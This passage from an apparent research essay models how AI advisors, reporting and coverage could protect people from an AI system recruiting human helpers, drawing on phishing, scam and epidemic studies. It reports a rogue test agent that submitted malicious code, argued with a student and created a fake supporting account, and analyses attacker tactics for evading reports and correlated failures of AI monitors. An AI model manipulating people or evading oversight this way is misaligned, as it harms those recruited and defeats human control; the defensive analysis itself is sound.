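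Giving each person two different advisors, either of which can raise a warning, works much better against small plans because the attacker has to defeat both. If each advisor has a 5% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the floor falls from 5% to 0.25%. If the second advisor fails in half the cases where the first does, the floor is 2.5% (own arithmetic).

Research suggests that language models' failures are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the 33% expected by chance. Errors were more similar among models from the same company, and also among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike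 and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve, and that a model marking other models' answers gives higher scores to models that resemble it. An advisor might therefore be too lenient towards an attacker built on a similar model, though the paper did not test this.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) provides the figure closest to f. All 67 models tested failed on the same 5.2% of maths problems, more than twice the rate predicted by the correlations between pairs of models. That rate rests on only 17 problems, and maths is very different from manipulation. But the result shows that adding more models may not remove a shared failure, and that correlations between pairs can underestimate how often a large group fails together.

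*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that conclusions about excess agreement between models can change drastically with the choice of models, questions and baseline. Two models may agree on a wrong answer simply because the question is misleading. The reason they agree matters less for f, because a message that misleads every advisor is dangerous in any case.

Combining protections can still help when their failures are only partly independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI coding agents write 48 versions of the same program and ran them on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Yet taking the majority answer from groups of three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

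However, majority voting may not be the best rule for advisors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the majority often outvoted the models that were correct. Letting any one advisor raise a warning avoids this problem but produces more false alarms. A second advisor would increase the roughly 50 false alarms a year in the earlier example to about 97 (own arithmetic, assuming the two advisors' false alarms are independent). The user would also have to pay for both advisors and let both read private messages.

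Requiring another person's approval, or following a fixed rule against paid tasks for strangers, may back up an AI advisor better than a second AI model would, because these protections would probably share fewer of the advisor's flaws.

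## How protected people can shield the unprotected

Even when an attacker contacts everyone directly, with no chains of recruitment to break, people with advisors can make others safer. They can report the attempt so that someone can stop the attacker before it reaches the next person. They also waste the attacker's effort, and an attacker that needs to make a profit may give up if too many people do this.

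A bystander's warning has helped protect someone from a real AI agent. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that a student, Sinan Can Demir, publicly warned a software maintainer about malicious code from an agent in the AI Security Institute's tests, and the maintainer then rejected the code. The agent argued with Demir and created a second account to take its side. Demir began to doubt his conclusions, but he ran the code in an isolated test environment and confirmed it was malicious.

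### The race between recruitment and reporting

Suppose the attacker approaches people one at a time and a single report ends its campaign. Each person approached becomes a helper with probability a and reports the attacker with probability b. Otherwise nothing happens, and the attacker moves on to the next person.

- The attacker gets a helper before any report if the first approach yields a helper, or if the first yields nothing and the second yields a helper, and so on. The probability is a + (1 − a − b)a + (1 − a − b)²a + …, which adds up to a/(a + b).
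- After each helper, the race starts again with the same odds. The attacker therefore gets k helpers before the first report with probability (a/(a + b))^k.

In the worked example with only 10% coverage and perfect protection, if 1% of the protected people who are approached report it, a is 0.9 × 0.0001, or 0.00009, and b is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. The first report comes after about 1,000 approaches on average, and the attacker can expect only 0.09 helpers by then. The attacker's chance of getting three helpers before the first report is about 0.06%. Without reporting, the attacker would have a 99.7% chance of getting three helpers even at 90% coverage.

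The authorities may not act on one report. If it takes m reports to end the campaign, the attacker wins when at least k of the first k + m − 1 approaches that yield either a helper or a report yield helpers. For three helpers and ten reports, that means at least three out of 12. The table gives the attacker's chance of success (own arithmetic, with the same assumptions):

| Coverage | No reporting | One report ends it | Ten reports end it | 100 reports end it |
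|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | ~100% | 12% | 98% | ~100% |
| 5% | ~100% | 0.4% | 30% | ~100% |
| 10% | ~100% | 0.06% | 7% | 99% |
| 50% | ~100% | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 8% |
| 90% | 99.7% | ~0% | ~0% | 0.02% |

The formula does not include N, the number of people the attacker can approach. An attacker can overcome coverage alone by approaching more people, but it can't overcome reporting this way, because approaching more people brings more reports as well as more helpers.

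Reporting matters much more here than resistance. If the advisors did not make their users less likely to agree, but 1% of users reported the approach, the attacker's chance of success at 10% coverage would be 0.08% instead of 0.06%. It would also be 0.08% if nobody had an advisor and 1 person in 1,000 reported the approach unprompted (own arithmetic).

The attacker can improve its chance of success by making offers that more people accept. If 1 unprotected person in 100 would take a harmless-looking job, the attacker's chance at 10% coverage is 73%, even if a single report ends the campaign. The chance would probably be higher in practice, because fewer people would see anything to report. The attacker can also avoid people who have advisors if it can tell who they are. Avoiding nine out of ten of them would raise its chance in the original example from 0.06% to 11% (own arithmetic).

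### What has to happen after a report

The formula assumes that every report leads to someone stopping the attacker. That requires somebody to collect the reports, recognize which ones concern the same attacker, and believe them. Recognizing related reports is fairly easy when thousands of people get the same email, and harder when an AI system writes a different message to each person. An attacker can also contest the reports, as the agent did with Demir.

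Stopping the attacker may be the hardest part. If a report closes only one account, the attacker can open another. At 10% coverage, an account recruits an average of 0.09 helpers before its first report, so the attacker would need about 33 accounts to find three helpers (own arithmetic), which would be inconvenient but would hardly stop them.

People in Ukraine have reported thousands of Russian recruitment attempts, yet Russia has still recruited hundreds of people, because Ukraine can arrest recruits but can't shut down Russian intelligence. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's "Bust FSB agent" chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts* (2025) describes a chatbot for reporting these attempts to Ukraine's security service. It had received more than 5,000 reports by April 2025, and the authorities had detained more than 600 people over 18 months, which is about eight reports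 for each person detained. If one report had been enough to end the Russian campaign, Russia would have had only about a 0.1% chance of getting even three recruits first (own arithmetic, counting only recruits who were detained).

An AI system might be easier to stop, since its operator can switch it off. In the AI Security Institute's case, the Institute ran the agent itself. Thubron writes in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* that staff noticed unusual network traffic and within roughly an hour had stopped the evaluations and cut off access to the most capable models. Demir's warning protected the maintainer, but the Institute's own monitoring ended the campaign. Nobody could switch off an AI system in this way if it were running on servers it had secretly rented or stolen.

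The response to a report also has to be fast. At 10% coverage in the worked example, the attacker's chance of success stays below 5% if it can make no more than about 8,000 approaches after the first report. An attacker that spreads a million approaches over a month takes nearly six hours to make 8,000, but one that makes the million in a day takes less than 12 minutes (own arithmetic). If the attacker approaches everybody at once, reporting can't prevent any recruitment, and it can help only if someone finds the helpers before they have done what the attacker needs.

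### How quickly and accurately people report

The best evidence on how quickly people report attacks comes from *Phishing in Organizations*, a 15-month experiment that gave more than 21,000 employees of a company a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of the reports on simulated phishing arrived within five minutes of the email, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. The study estimates that if attackers emailed 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report it, and the first report would very probably arrive within five minutes. The researchers had to estimate this because they sent each simulated email at random times and never saw how employees would react to a mass mailing.

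Employees didn't tire of reporting over the 15 months, and those who were told they had caught a malicious email went on to report more. In the last five months, the company received 918 reports of real phishing. The researchers searched for similar emails and traced these reports to 252 large campaigns totaling 28,830 emails. Most of the recipients had reported nothing, but a working system could have removed the emails from their inboxes too, which is what epidemiologists call indirect protection.

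Of the simulated emails, 4% led to a dangerous action. If 10% led to a report, and the first report ended the attack at once, an attacker who needed one victim would still succeed 29% of the time, while one who needed three would succeed only about 2% of the time (own arithmetic). Like coverage, reporting is therefore weakest against attacks that need only one victim.

Outside a company, the response is slower. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tracked phishing campaigns that imitated a large financial company in 2018 and 2019. The average campaign lasted 21 hours from its first victim to its last. Security organisations detected it about nine hours after the first victim. By then, the phishing pages had already received about 62% of their victims' visits. Browser warnings peaked about seven hours after detection. The largest tenth of the attacks accounted for 89%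 of victims, and some stayed online for as long as nine months, so the average response time is a poor measure of the response to the most harmful attacks.

The British public sends suspicious emails to a free service run by the National Cyber Security Centre. In 2020, according to Police Professional's *One million scam reports in just two months*, the Centre removed 10% of scams within an hour of a report and 40% within a day. Removal has probably become faster, since Netcraft, which does this work for the Centre, claims in *A Decade of Proactive Protection* (2026) that it now removes more than half of phishing addresses within an hour. Tetbury Town Council's *55 million suspicious emails reported by the public* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the service had received 55.7 million reports and removed 250,000 scams, or one scam for every 223 reports (own arithmetic). But removing a website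 stops only scams that need one, and a recruiter that works through conversation can carry on from another account.

Ukraine's reporting line is a closer parallel. LB.ua's *The SBU chat-bot on recruitment attempts has already received over 18,000 reports* (2026) quotes a security service adviser as saying that officers also visit schools to explain how recruiters work. A few days after one visit, a student reported an approach, and her report prevented a crime and identified the handler. The Security Service of Ukraine's *The FSB will become anyone to make you a traitor* (2026) counts more than 300 acts of sabotage and terrorism in 2026 and says the authorities prevented 84. It doesn't say how many they prevented because of reports, so the contribution of reporting is unclear.

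The same adviser describes a kind of recruitment that reporting can do little to stop, because the targets think they are already helping the authorities and have no reason to call them. Recruiters phone elderly people and claim to be from the Ukrainian security service. When officers detained one retired soldier, he couldn't believe that he had not been working for his own country.

### False reports and privacy

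People who report by hand make a manageable number of mistakes. In the company experiment, employees' reports were correct 68% of the time, or 79% if spam counts. They reported 7,191 messages, not including the simulated emails, and about half were harmless. An automatic filter handled more than 90% of these reports, leaving staff to check about 1.5 a day.

An advisor that reported every alert automatically would send in far more false reports than real ones. The advisor in the earlier example catches 90% of recruiters but wrongly flags 5% of a person's 1,000 other conversations each year. If 100,000 people used it, it would send in about 5 million false reports a year and at most 90,000 real ones. If the same people instead made the reports themselves, at the rate the company's employees reported real emails, they would send in about 27,000 (own arithmetic). The authorities could wait for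 several reports about the same account before acting, but that would make the attacker much more likely to succeed, as the table above shows.

False reports can also be malicious. An attacker could bury real reports under invented ones, or report honest people to get their accounts closed. Russia already targets Ukraine's reporting system. *"Burn the FSB agent" effectively*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, warns of fake copies of the chatbot, through which recruiters could learn who has tried to report them. Zoria (2026) reports in *Russia is stepping up fake Ukrainian government pages as bait* that Russian intelligence also uses fake official pages to collect data on their subscribers.

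The loss of privacy falls mainly on innocent people. In the example above, more than 98% of the conversations that the advisors passed on would have nothing to do with recruitment. Many would be private, and the other person in each conversation would not have agreed to share it. Users who knew that their advisor could send their messages to the police might switch it off or avoid sensitive subjects. The risk is greater where a government might use the reports to look for dissent.

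Reporting can work without most of this intrusion, because stopping a campaign takes few reports. The advisor could draft a report containing only the recruiter's account and a description of the offer, and leave it to the user to send it. If that halved the number of reports, the attacker's chance of success at 10% coverage would still be only about 0.4% if one report ends the campaign, but around 30% if it takes ten (own arithmetic). A system that respects privacy therefore depends on authorities acting on a small number of good reports.

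### When victims are too rare to pay

Protected people can also shield others without reporting anything, by making an attack unprofitable. Herley (2012) observes in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that scammers also have false positives, the many people they spend effort on who will never pay. The profit from the few who do pay has to cover that effort.

Let d be the density of viable victims, meaning the share of people who would pay if attacked. Attacking a viable victim brings a net gain G, and attacking anyone else loses the cost of the attempt, C. Attacking everyone is profitable if dG is greater than (1 − d)C, which is the same as

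d > C/(G + C)

If 1% of people are viable victims, each success has to bring in at least 99 times the cost of a failure for the scammer to break even. If the share of viable victims falls below the break-even point, a scammer who can't tell people apart should give up. The remaining viable victims then escape even though nothing about them has changed. Herley writes that they "get a free-ride" on everyone else's protection.

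Scammers can guess who is likely to pay, and Herley models this by giving each person a score that is higher, on average, for viable victims. When viable people become rarer, the scammer has to attack only those with higher scores to limit losses from false positives, and so misses more of the people who would have paid. In one of his examples, a success is worth nine times the cost of a failure, and the scammer can tell a viable person from a non-viable one 90% of the time. The most profitable strategy attacks 82% of viable people when they make up 10% of the population, but only 34% when they make up 1%. A tenfold drop in the share of viable people therefore reduces the number of victims by a factor of 24.

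Perfectly protecting 90% of people would produce this fall in density, provided the scammer couldn't tell who was protected. This would give unprotected people substantial indirect protection, since a viable person among them would have a 34% chance of becoming a victim, down from 82%. The effect is stronger at lower densities. When the gain is 100 times the cost, a fall from 1 viable person in 100,000 to 1 in a million cuts the number of victims about a thousandfold.

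Herley uses this to explain why scam emails so often mention Nigeria, as 51% of those in one online collection did. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but corresponding with the people who reply is a lot of work. An absurd story puts off nearly everyone who would see through the scam later, so the scammer spends time only on the most gullible. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed, and that scammers may be copying a format that worked for others. Herley's break-even calculation doesn't depend on his explanation of the Nigerian emails.

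For recruitment, the density of viable people is p(1 − cE), the average agreement rate after protection. Setting it equal to C/(G + C) and solving for c gives the coverage at which indiscriminate approaches stop paying:

c = (1 − C/(p(G + C)))/E

This again has the form of the herd immunity threshold, with p(G + C)/C in place of R0. In the worked example, if an approach costs one cent and a helper is worth $1,000, the threshold is 90% with perfect protection. It rises to 99% if the cost falls to a tenth of a cent, and to 99.9% at a hundredth of a cent (own arithmetic). Cheaper AI therefore raises the threshold, but the number of people the attacker approaches doesn't affect it.

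### An attacker with cheap approaches and no need for profit

Herley acknowledges limits to his argument. An attack that costs nothing makes a profit as long as anyone is viable, and an attacker with unlimited resources who places unlimited value on each victim will attack everyone. An AI system comes closer to meeting these conditions than a human scammer does. It can hold the long conversations that made Nigerian scams laborious, and it can hold thousands of them at once. It also has less need to guess in advance who is viable, because it can talk to everyone and find out.

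An attacker that wants to carry out a plan also compares the total cost with its budget rather than seeking a profit on each person. The 3 million approaches it needs on average to find three helpers at 99% coverage would cost $30,000 at one cent each and $300 at a hundredth of a cent (own arithmetic). With a fixed budget, a lower agreement rate reduces the number of helpers in proportion, and the attacker has no reason to give up early. The much steeper fall in Herley's model comes from attackers who ignore viable people because looking for them isn't profitable.

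Even an AI attacker may have to pay its helpers, supply equipment and check that they have done the work, because they act in the physical world. Defenders can make the attacker spend more money and effort by using decoys, which Herley suggests as a way to lower the density of real victims. Here, a decoy would be a person or an advisor that pretends to agree to help.

If 1 in 10,000 people would really help and 1 in 1,000 approaches reached a decoy, 10 out of 11 recruits would be fake. An attacker that picked three at random would have a 0.08% chance of getting three real helpers (own arithmetic). The formula is the same as for the race, with decoys in place of reports. Unlike reports, decoys work even if the attacker approaches everybody at once. The attacker could test its recruits with small tasks or give the same job to several of them, but both take time and reveal more of the plan to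 people who may report it.

The risk of exposure may be the largest deterrent to manipulation that AI doesn't reduce. Herley assumes that online scammers run little risk of arrest and are limited mainly by effort. The opposite might be true for an AI system that its developer could shut down, because sending messages takes it almost no effort, but a single believed report could lead to its shutdown. If nobody can shut it down, neither effort nor exposure does much to deter it.

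### Coverage levels that protect

With one report enough to end the campaign, the attacker's chance of finding three helpers is 5% when a/b is about 0.58. Let r be the share of protected people who report an approach. With perfect protection, a is p(1 − c) and b is cr, so the coverage needed is

c = p/(p + 0.58r)

For ten reports, 0.0775 takes the place of 0.58, and for 100 reports 0.0081 does. The table compares these levels with the coverage needed if nobody reports (own arithmetic, with r = 1%, k = 3 and, for the second column, a million people approached):

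| Agreement rate | No reporting | One report ends it | Ten reports end it | 100 reports end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.2% | 1.7% | 11% | 55% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.92% | 15% | 56% | 93% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.992% | 63% | 93% | 99.2% |

An ordinary public programme could reach several of these levels. They hold however many approaches the attacker makes, but only if the response is faster than the attacker and stops it. If the attacker approaches a million people at once, or nobody can shut it down, the second column applies again.

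If the attacker wants a profit and each approach costs something, there is a protective level of coverage. In the example where an approach costs one cent and a helper is worth $1,000 to the attacker, that level is 90%. If the attacker will instead spend its whole budget to find three people, cost only limits how many people it can approach. A budget of $10,000 pays for a million approaches at one cent each, so the level is again the 99.2% in the table. At a tenth of a cent each, it is 99.92% (own arithmetic).

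## When recruits bring in others: the case with an epidemic threshold

In the calculations so far, an attacker's helpers recruit nobody. If they bring in friends or colleagues, recruitment spreads from person to person as measles does and has a real herd immunity threshold. How much the threshold helps defenders depends on whether they want to stop recruitment from growing out of control or to keep the attacker from finding even a few helpers.

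The simplest model assumes that protection cuts the chance of agreeing to a request by the same proportion, E, whether a stranger or a friend makes it. There are reasons to doubt this assumption, but the model shows what coverage could achieve if it were true.

### How a chain grows or dies out

A *branching process* is a chain in which each member produces a random number of successors. Each person the attacker recruits directly starts a chain, the people they bring in are the next generation, and so on. Let R0 be the average number of people each recruit brings in when nobody has protection. As with a vaccine, coverage lowers this average to R = R0(1 − cE).

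The nth generation of a chain adds R^n new people on average. The chance that a generation contains anyone can't be higher than its average size, because every generation that isn't empty has at least one person. With R = 0.75, the chance that a chain is still going after 10 generations is therefore at most 5.6%, and after 20 generations at most 0.3% (own arithmetic). This limit shrinks towards zero whenever R is below 1, so every chain eventually ends.

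When R is above 1, a chain can still end by chance. Suppose R is 1.5 and the number of people each recruit brings in follows a Poisson distribution. About 22% of recruits then bring in nobody, and 42% of chains die out. The other 58% keep growing until they run short of people to recruit. An attacker with five direct recruits has a 99% chance that at least one chain keeps growing (own arithmetic).

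### The expected total

When R is below 1, each direct recruit leads to 1 + R + R² + … people on average, including that recruit. This adds up to 1/(1 − R). The attacker can expect Np(1 − cE) direct recruits, so

expected total = Np(1 − cE)/(1 − R0(1 − cE))

Coverage appears twice because it reduces both the number of chains that start and the length of each one. The next table applies the formula to the worked example with R0 = 1.5 (own arithmetic, with perfect protection and, for the last column, Poisson numbers of recruits):

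| Coverage | R | Direct recruits | Recruits in all | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5 | 100 | no limit | ~100% |
| 40% | 0.9 | 60 | 600 | ~100% |
| 50% | 0.75 | 50 | 200 | ~100% |
| 90% | 0.15 | 10 | 12 | 99.8% |
| 97% | 0.045 | 3 | 3.1 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.015 | 1 | 1.02 | 9% |

The herd immunity threshold is 33%. Just above it, a little more coverage makes a large difference, and going from 40% to 50% cuts the total number of recruits by two thirds. At 90% or more, chains of recruitment add very little to the number the attacker recruits directly.

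With R0 = 1.5 and the warden's efficacy of 0.535, the coverage threshold is 62%. Even if everyone had a warden, the attacker could expect about 47 direct recruits and 154 in all. If R0 were above 2.15, even full coverage with this warden would not bring R below 1. At R0 = 1.5, a protection needs an efficacy of at least one third to reach the threshold, which rules out advance training and the weaker of the live advisors in the trials (own arithmetic).

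Coverage now also protects people who have no advisor. An unprotected person's chance of becoming a helper is p/(1 − R), where p is the chance from the attacker's own approach and the rest comes from recruits the person knows. With R0 = 1.5 and perfect protection, this chance is 4 in 10,000 at 50% coverage and about 1.2 in 10,000 at 90%. It can never fall below p, here 1 in 10,000 (own arithmetic), because the attacker still contacts everyone and, as with tetanus, protecting other people doesn't reduce that direct risk.

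### Stopping growth and denying a few helpers

In the worked example, 33% coverage stops runaway growth, but holding the attacker's chance of getting three helpers to 5% takes 99.2% coverage. At 33%, the attacker still has 67 direct recruits, more than 20 times as many as it needs. The 99.2% figure is the same as it was without chains of recruitment, because R is only about 0.01 at that coverage.

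The threshold matters more when direct contact doesn't give the attacker enough people. The table compares three cases, with a million people approached (own arithmetic, with perfect protection):

| Agreement rate | Helpers needed | Coverage that holds success to 5%, no chains | The same, with R0 = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 | 18% | 73% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | none needed | about 40% |

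In the second case, the attacker can expect only one direct recruit, but that person may bring in two others. If no one is protected, such chains of recruitment raise the attacker's chance of success from 8% to 51%. In the third case, the plan needs about as many people as a small traditional coup. Direct contact would supply only about 100 of them, so the plan depends on chains, and coverage slightly above the herd immunity threshold defeats it.

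Herd immunity is therefore a sensible goal against an attacker that wants a mass movement, but it is close to irrelevant against one that wants only three recruits and can already expect 100.

### When the attacker keeps recruiting

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when infected people keep arriving from abroad. In the usual models, an R0 below 1 means the disease disappears and stays away. Brauer and Van Den Driessche (2001), in *Models for transmission of disease with immigration of infectives*, analysed models with a steady inflow of infected people and found no *disease-free equilibrium*, a state without cases that would persist once reached. Henshaw and McCluskey (2015) reached the same result for a leaky vaccine.

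Guarello, Aguirre and Flores (2023), in *Quantifying the spread of communicable diseases with immigration of infectious individuals*, write the change in the number of infected people as the sum of spread within the population and arrivals from outside. When nobody in the population is infected, spread is zero but arrivals are not, so the number rises straight away. They conclude that R0 loses its usual meaning as a test of whether a disease will spread, and propose instead an index from −1 to 1 that indicates whether infections are rising or falling at a given moment.

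An attacker that keeps approaching people creates this kind of inflow. Suppose it spreads its million approaches evenly over 50 weeks and each helper stays active for 10 weeks on average. At 50% coverage and R0 = 1.5, it gains one direct recruit a week, and the number of active helpers settles at about 40. At 90% coverage, the number settles between two and three (own arithmetic, assuming perfect protection). R is below 1 in both cases, so every chain ends, but the attacker keeps starting new ones.

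R still determines how many people each direct recruit eventually adds and how quickly helpers disappear once the attacker stops. But whether there are any helpers at all depends on the inflow, and halving the inflow halves the number of helpers at any R below 1. Brauer and Van Den Driessche also modelled HIV in a prison, and their results suggested that screening new arrivals and quarantining those with the virus would considerably reduce infections. The closest equivalents for recruitment are limits on how many strangers an account can contact and a reporting system that shuts the attacker down.

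### "Psychological herd immunity"

Psychologists who study misinformation have asked whether training enough people could protect a whole population. The term "psychological herd immunity" goes back at least to the title of a 2021 paper by Basol, Roozenbeek and colleagues, which tested two kinds of training against false claims about COVID-19. Sander van der Linden, a co-author, returned to the idea in his book *Foolproof* (2023). In an extract published by CREST, a British centre for security research, he says the ultimate question is whether enough people can be inoculated, since only then would misinformation have no chance to spread.

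*Psychological inoculation can reduce susceptibility to misinformation in large rational agent networks* (Pilditch, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2022) simulates 1,000 citizens over 25 rounds. In each round, citizens receive claims from a broadcaster or from each other, reject those that seem unreliable or manipulative, and adjust their beliefs. They may then pass on what they heard, and they cut ties with people whose claims they no longer find credible. Training makes citizens better at spotting signs of manipulation, but the benefit soon starts to fade. Trained citizens sometimes share the training, so protection can also spread from person to person.

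The main comparison was between no training, training 60% of citizens at the start, and training 20% in each of three sessions. Both training schedules eventually made the population about equally good at spotting manipulation. Training 60% at the start did more to stop citizens from moving towards a biased broadcaster's view, because most beliefs formed in the early rounds. Citizens rarely rejected true claims.

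Pilditch and colleagues describe this as proof in principle that herd immunity is achievable, while admitting that 60% is "probably optimistic". Their evidence for a threshold is weak because these comparisons don't show what happens as coverage gradually rises. The two schedules also differ in coverage, not just timing. Each session picks citizens at random from the whole population, including those already trained, so three sessions of 20% reach only about 49% of the population (my calculation, before any sharing).

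The broadcaster also resembles the attacker in the worked example because it sends its message directly to every citizen. Training made the message less persuasive but could not stop citizens from receiving it. Ordinary citizens in the simulation never spread misinformation on purpose, whereas a recruit who brings in friends may know what they are doing.

A later paper, *IPSR Model* (Rai, Sharma and Meena, 2025), has an explicit threshold. It divides people into those who know nothing about a false claim, those who have had training (prebunking), those who are spreading the claim, and those who have heard it but aren't spreading it. Its condition for an outbreak is equivalent to R0(1 − cE) > 1, where c is the share of people trained and E is the proportion by which training cuts their chance of spreading the claim. The paper's chosen rates give an R0 of 2.5, from which we calculated the thresholds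 ourselves. If E is 90%, as in one of the simulations, the coverage threshold is 67%. If E is 50%, as in another, R is still 1.25 even when everyone is trained.

In the first of these simulations, 37% of people had been trained when the claim appeared. This was well below the threshold, but the outbreak was still clearly smaller than with no training, much as partial vaccination makes an epidemic smaller.

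Rai and colleagues also model people forgetting their training. In the long run, the trained share of the population depends on how quickly people are trained compared with how quickly they forget. If they forget twice as fast as they are trained, only a third are protected. Staying at the 67% threshold would require training people twice as fast as they forget (own arithmetic). A single campaign could push R below 1 for a while, but R could rise again as people forget.

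Every outbreak in this model starts with one spreader, and nobody adds more later, so the claim always dies out eventually. The model therefore can't represent an attacker that keeps approaching people. Its rates are also assumed, and Rai and colleagues say real-world data to test the model are not yet available.

### Well-connected people

These thresholds assume that everyone has a similar number of contacts. In real social networks, some people have far more contacts than average, and a chain of recruitment is more likely to reach them.

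Suppose that 99% of people have 10 contacts and 1%, the hubs, have 1,000. The average person has about 20 contacts, but a contact picked at random from someone's list has about 507 on average, because about half of all connections lead to the hubs (own arithmetic). *Nonlinear spread of rumor and inoculation strategies* (Singh and Singh, 2012) starts from a basic model in which a rumour can spread through this network if its chance of passing along each connection is more than 1 in 507. If everyone had 20 contacts, the threshold would be 1 in 20. In a very large network whose hubs are big enough, the threshold falls to almost zero.

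Protecting people at random does little in such a network because it misses most of the hubs. Perfectly protecting the 1% who are hubs would remove them from every chain and leave only people with 10 contacts or fewer. Singh and Singh also found that targeted protection raised the threshold much more than random protection did. They point out, though, that someone with 1,000 acquaintances can't contact them all at once. When they included this limit in their model, rumours spread less easily.

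Furutani, Akiyama and colleagues (2025), in *Network Prebunking Problem*, tested targeting on two networks of Twitter users who had shared news stories. The networks had 30,813 and 75,915 members, including the source of the stories, and the researchers could train at most 200 of them. Training halved a person's susceptibility on average. Training 200 people chosen at random failed to suppress the spread of misinformation, as the simple formula predicts. Two hundred people are 0.3% of the larger network, so training them would lower R by only about 0.1% (own arithmetic). Choosing the people with the most connections helped a little. The most effective method was an algorithm that looked for people likely to both receive and believe the misinformation.

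That algorithm needs an estimate of each person's susceptibility, and it worked less well as the estimates became less accurate. Targeting is also limited against recruitment, because protecting hubs shortens the chains but hardly reduces the number of people recruited directly by the attacker, unless hubs are also more willing to help the attacker.

### How far real referral chains go

An R0 of 1.5 is an assumption, and reaching it would take a lot of persuading. Each recruit would have to ask 15,000 acquaintances if they agreed as rarely as strangers do in the worked example, or 15 if one in 10 agreed (own arithmetic).

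In 2009, DARPA, the US military's research agency, placed ten red weather balloons around the country and challenged teams to find them. *Time Critical Social Mobilization* (Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues, 2010) describes how a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won in under nine hours. The team had recruited almost 4,400 people in about 36 hours by paying for referrals as well as balloons. Whoever found a balloon received $2,000, the person who had recruited the finder received $1,000, the person who had recruited that recruiter received $500, and so on. According to *Recruiting Hay to Find Needles* (2019), which used the same scheme for an innovation contest, these payments give people a reason to tell even those who wouldn't be interested themselves but might know someone who is.

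Even with these rewards, each person recruited only 0.80 others on average. Most recruited nobody, but a few recruited a great many. The recruits formed 845 trees, the deepest with 14 levels. The largest tree contained 602 people, or about 14% of everyone who joined (own arithmetic).

The 0.80 does not establish that R was below 1. Everyone except the 845 people at the top of the trees had exactly one recruiter, so the average number of recruits per person had to be about 1 − 845/4,400, or 0.81. An average calculated this way is always below 1, even if recruitment is growing rapidly when the count ends (own arithmetic). Some late arrivals might have recruited others if the contest had gone on longer, so the true R could have been above 0.80, and possibly above 1.

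Pickard and colleagues compare their results with an online newsletter that entered subscribers in a lottery if they recommended it to friends. Those who did so invited 2.96 people on average, of whom 0.26, or about 9%, signed up. The largest of 7,188 chains reached 146 people over three months. Because this campaign kept slowing down, it is stronger evidence than the balloon contest that R was below 1.

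Well-known successes can give the opposite impression. Pickard and colleagues also mention a study of online petitions in which more than 90% of the people in the chains had passed it to exactly one other person who signed. Other researchers attribute this pattern to selection, because the study could observe only petitions that had spread widely.

Content on social media can reach more people at once, but very few of them pass it on. *Digital cloning of online social networks* (Puri, Hassler and colleagues, 2024) collected posts from about 10,000 active X users connected to the spread of a vaccine conspiracy theory. Assuming that all of a user's followers saw each post, 0.37% of views led to a repost. At that rate, each repost has to reach about 270 new people to lead to one more on average (own arithmetic). Users with large audiences can easily reach that many people, but most private conversations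 reach far fewer.

None of these activities is much like helping with a crime. Reposting is free, and hunting for balloons was legal, public and possibly lucrative. People recruiting for something secret would probably ask fewer acquaintances, although a harmless-looking paid job might spread about as well as the balloon contest did. The next table shows how many helpers the attacker in the worked example could expect at the R0 values measured for the newsletter and the contest, alongside the assumed 1.5 (own arithmetic, with perfect protection):

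| Coverage | No chains | R0 = 0.26 | R0 = 0.80 | R0 = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 135 | 500 | no limit |
| 50% | 50 | 57 | 83 | 200 |
| 90% | 10 | 10.3 | 10.9 | 11.8 |
| 97% | 3 | 3.02 | 3.07 | 3.14 |

At the two measured values, there is no herd immunity threshold because R is below 1 before anyone has protection. Coverage can still reduce recruitment more than it would if recruits didn't bring in others. At an R0 of 0.80, protecting half the population cuts the expected number of helpers from 500 to 83, and an unprotected person's risk falls by two thirds. But 83 helpers are far more than enough for a plan that needs three people.

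## Where personal recruitment departs from the epidemic model

The calculations for chains of recruits treat a request from a friend like an exposure to measles. They assume that protection works as well against a friend as against a stranger, that recruits ask people at random, that each request succeeds or fails independently of the others, and that protected people stay protected. All four assumptions are doubtful, and most of the errors favour the attacker. But recruits, unlike infected people, have to keep a secret, which favours the defenders.

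### Requests from friends

In April 2005, Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues emailed students at Indiana University a link to a fake login page (*Social Phishing*, 2005). They had identified the students' friends from social networking sites. When the email seemed to come from a friend, 349 of 487 students (72%) entered their real username and password, compared with 15 of 94 (16%) when it came from an invented person with a university address.

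Because of a coding error, another 260 students received a message that was addressed to someone else and seemed to come from themselves, and 53% of them still gave up their passwords.

The epidemic model can still hold when friends agree at a high rate, because R0 already includes that rate. The model fails if protection is weaker against friends, and the experiment gives an indirect reason to expect this. The login page's address plainly didn't belong to the university, and Jagatic and colleagues conclude that the apparent friendship led people to overlook such clues. Someone who overlooks a wrong address may also overlook an advisor's warning. None of the trials of live advisors involved a friend, so nobody knows how much weaker the protection would be.

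Friends also talk in places where no advisor is listening. If a warden with an efficacy of 0.535 followed only 40% of the conversations in which friends made requests, its efficacy against those requests would be about 0.21 (own arithmetic). A friend may also sincerely believe in the plan, in which case there is no deception for the advisor to detect. Even a firm rule against paid tasks for strangers doesn't cover a request from a cousin.

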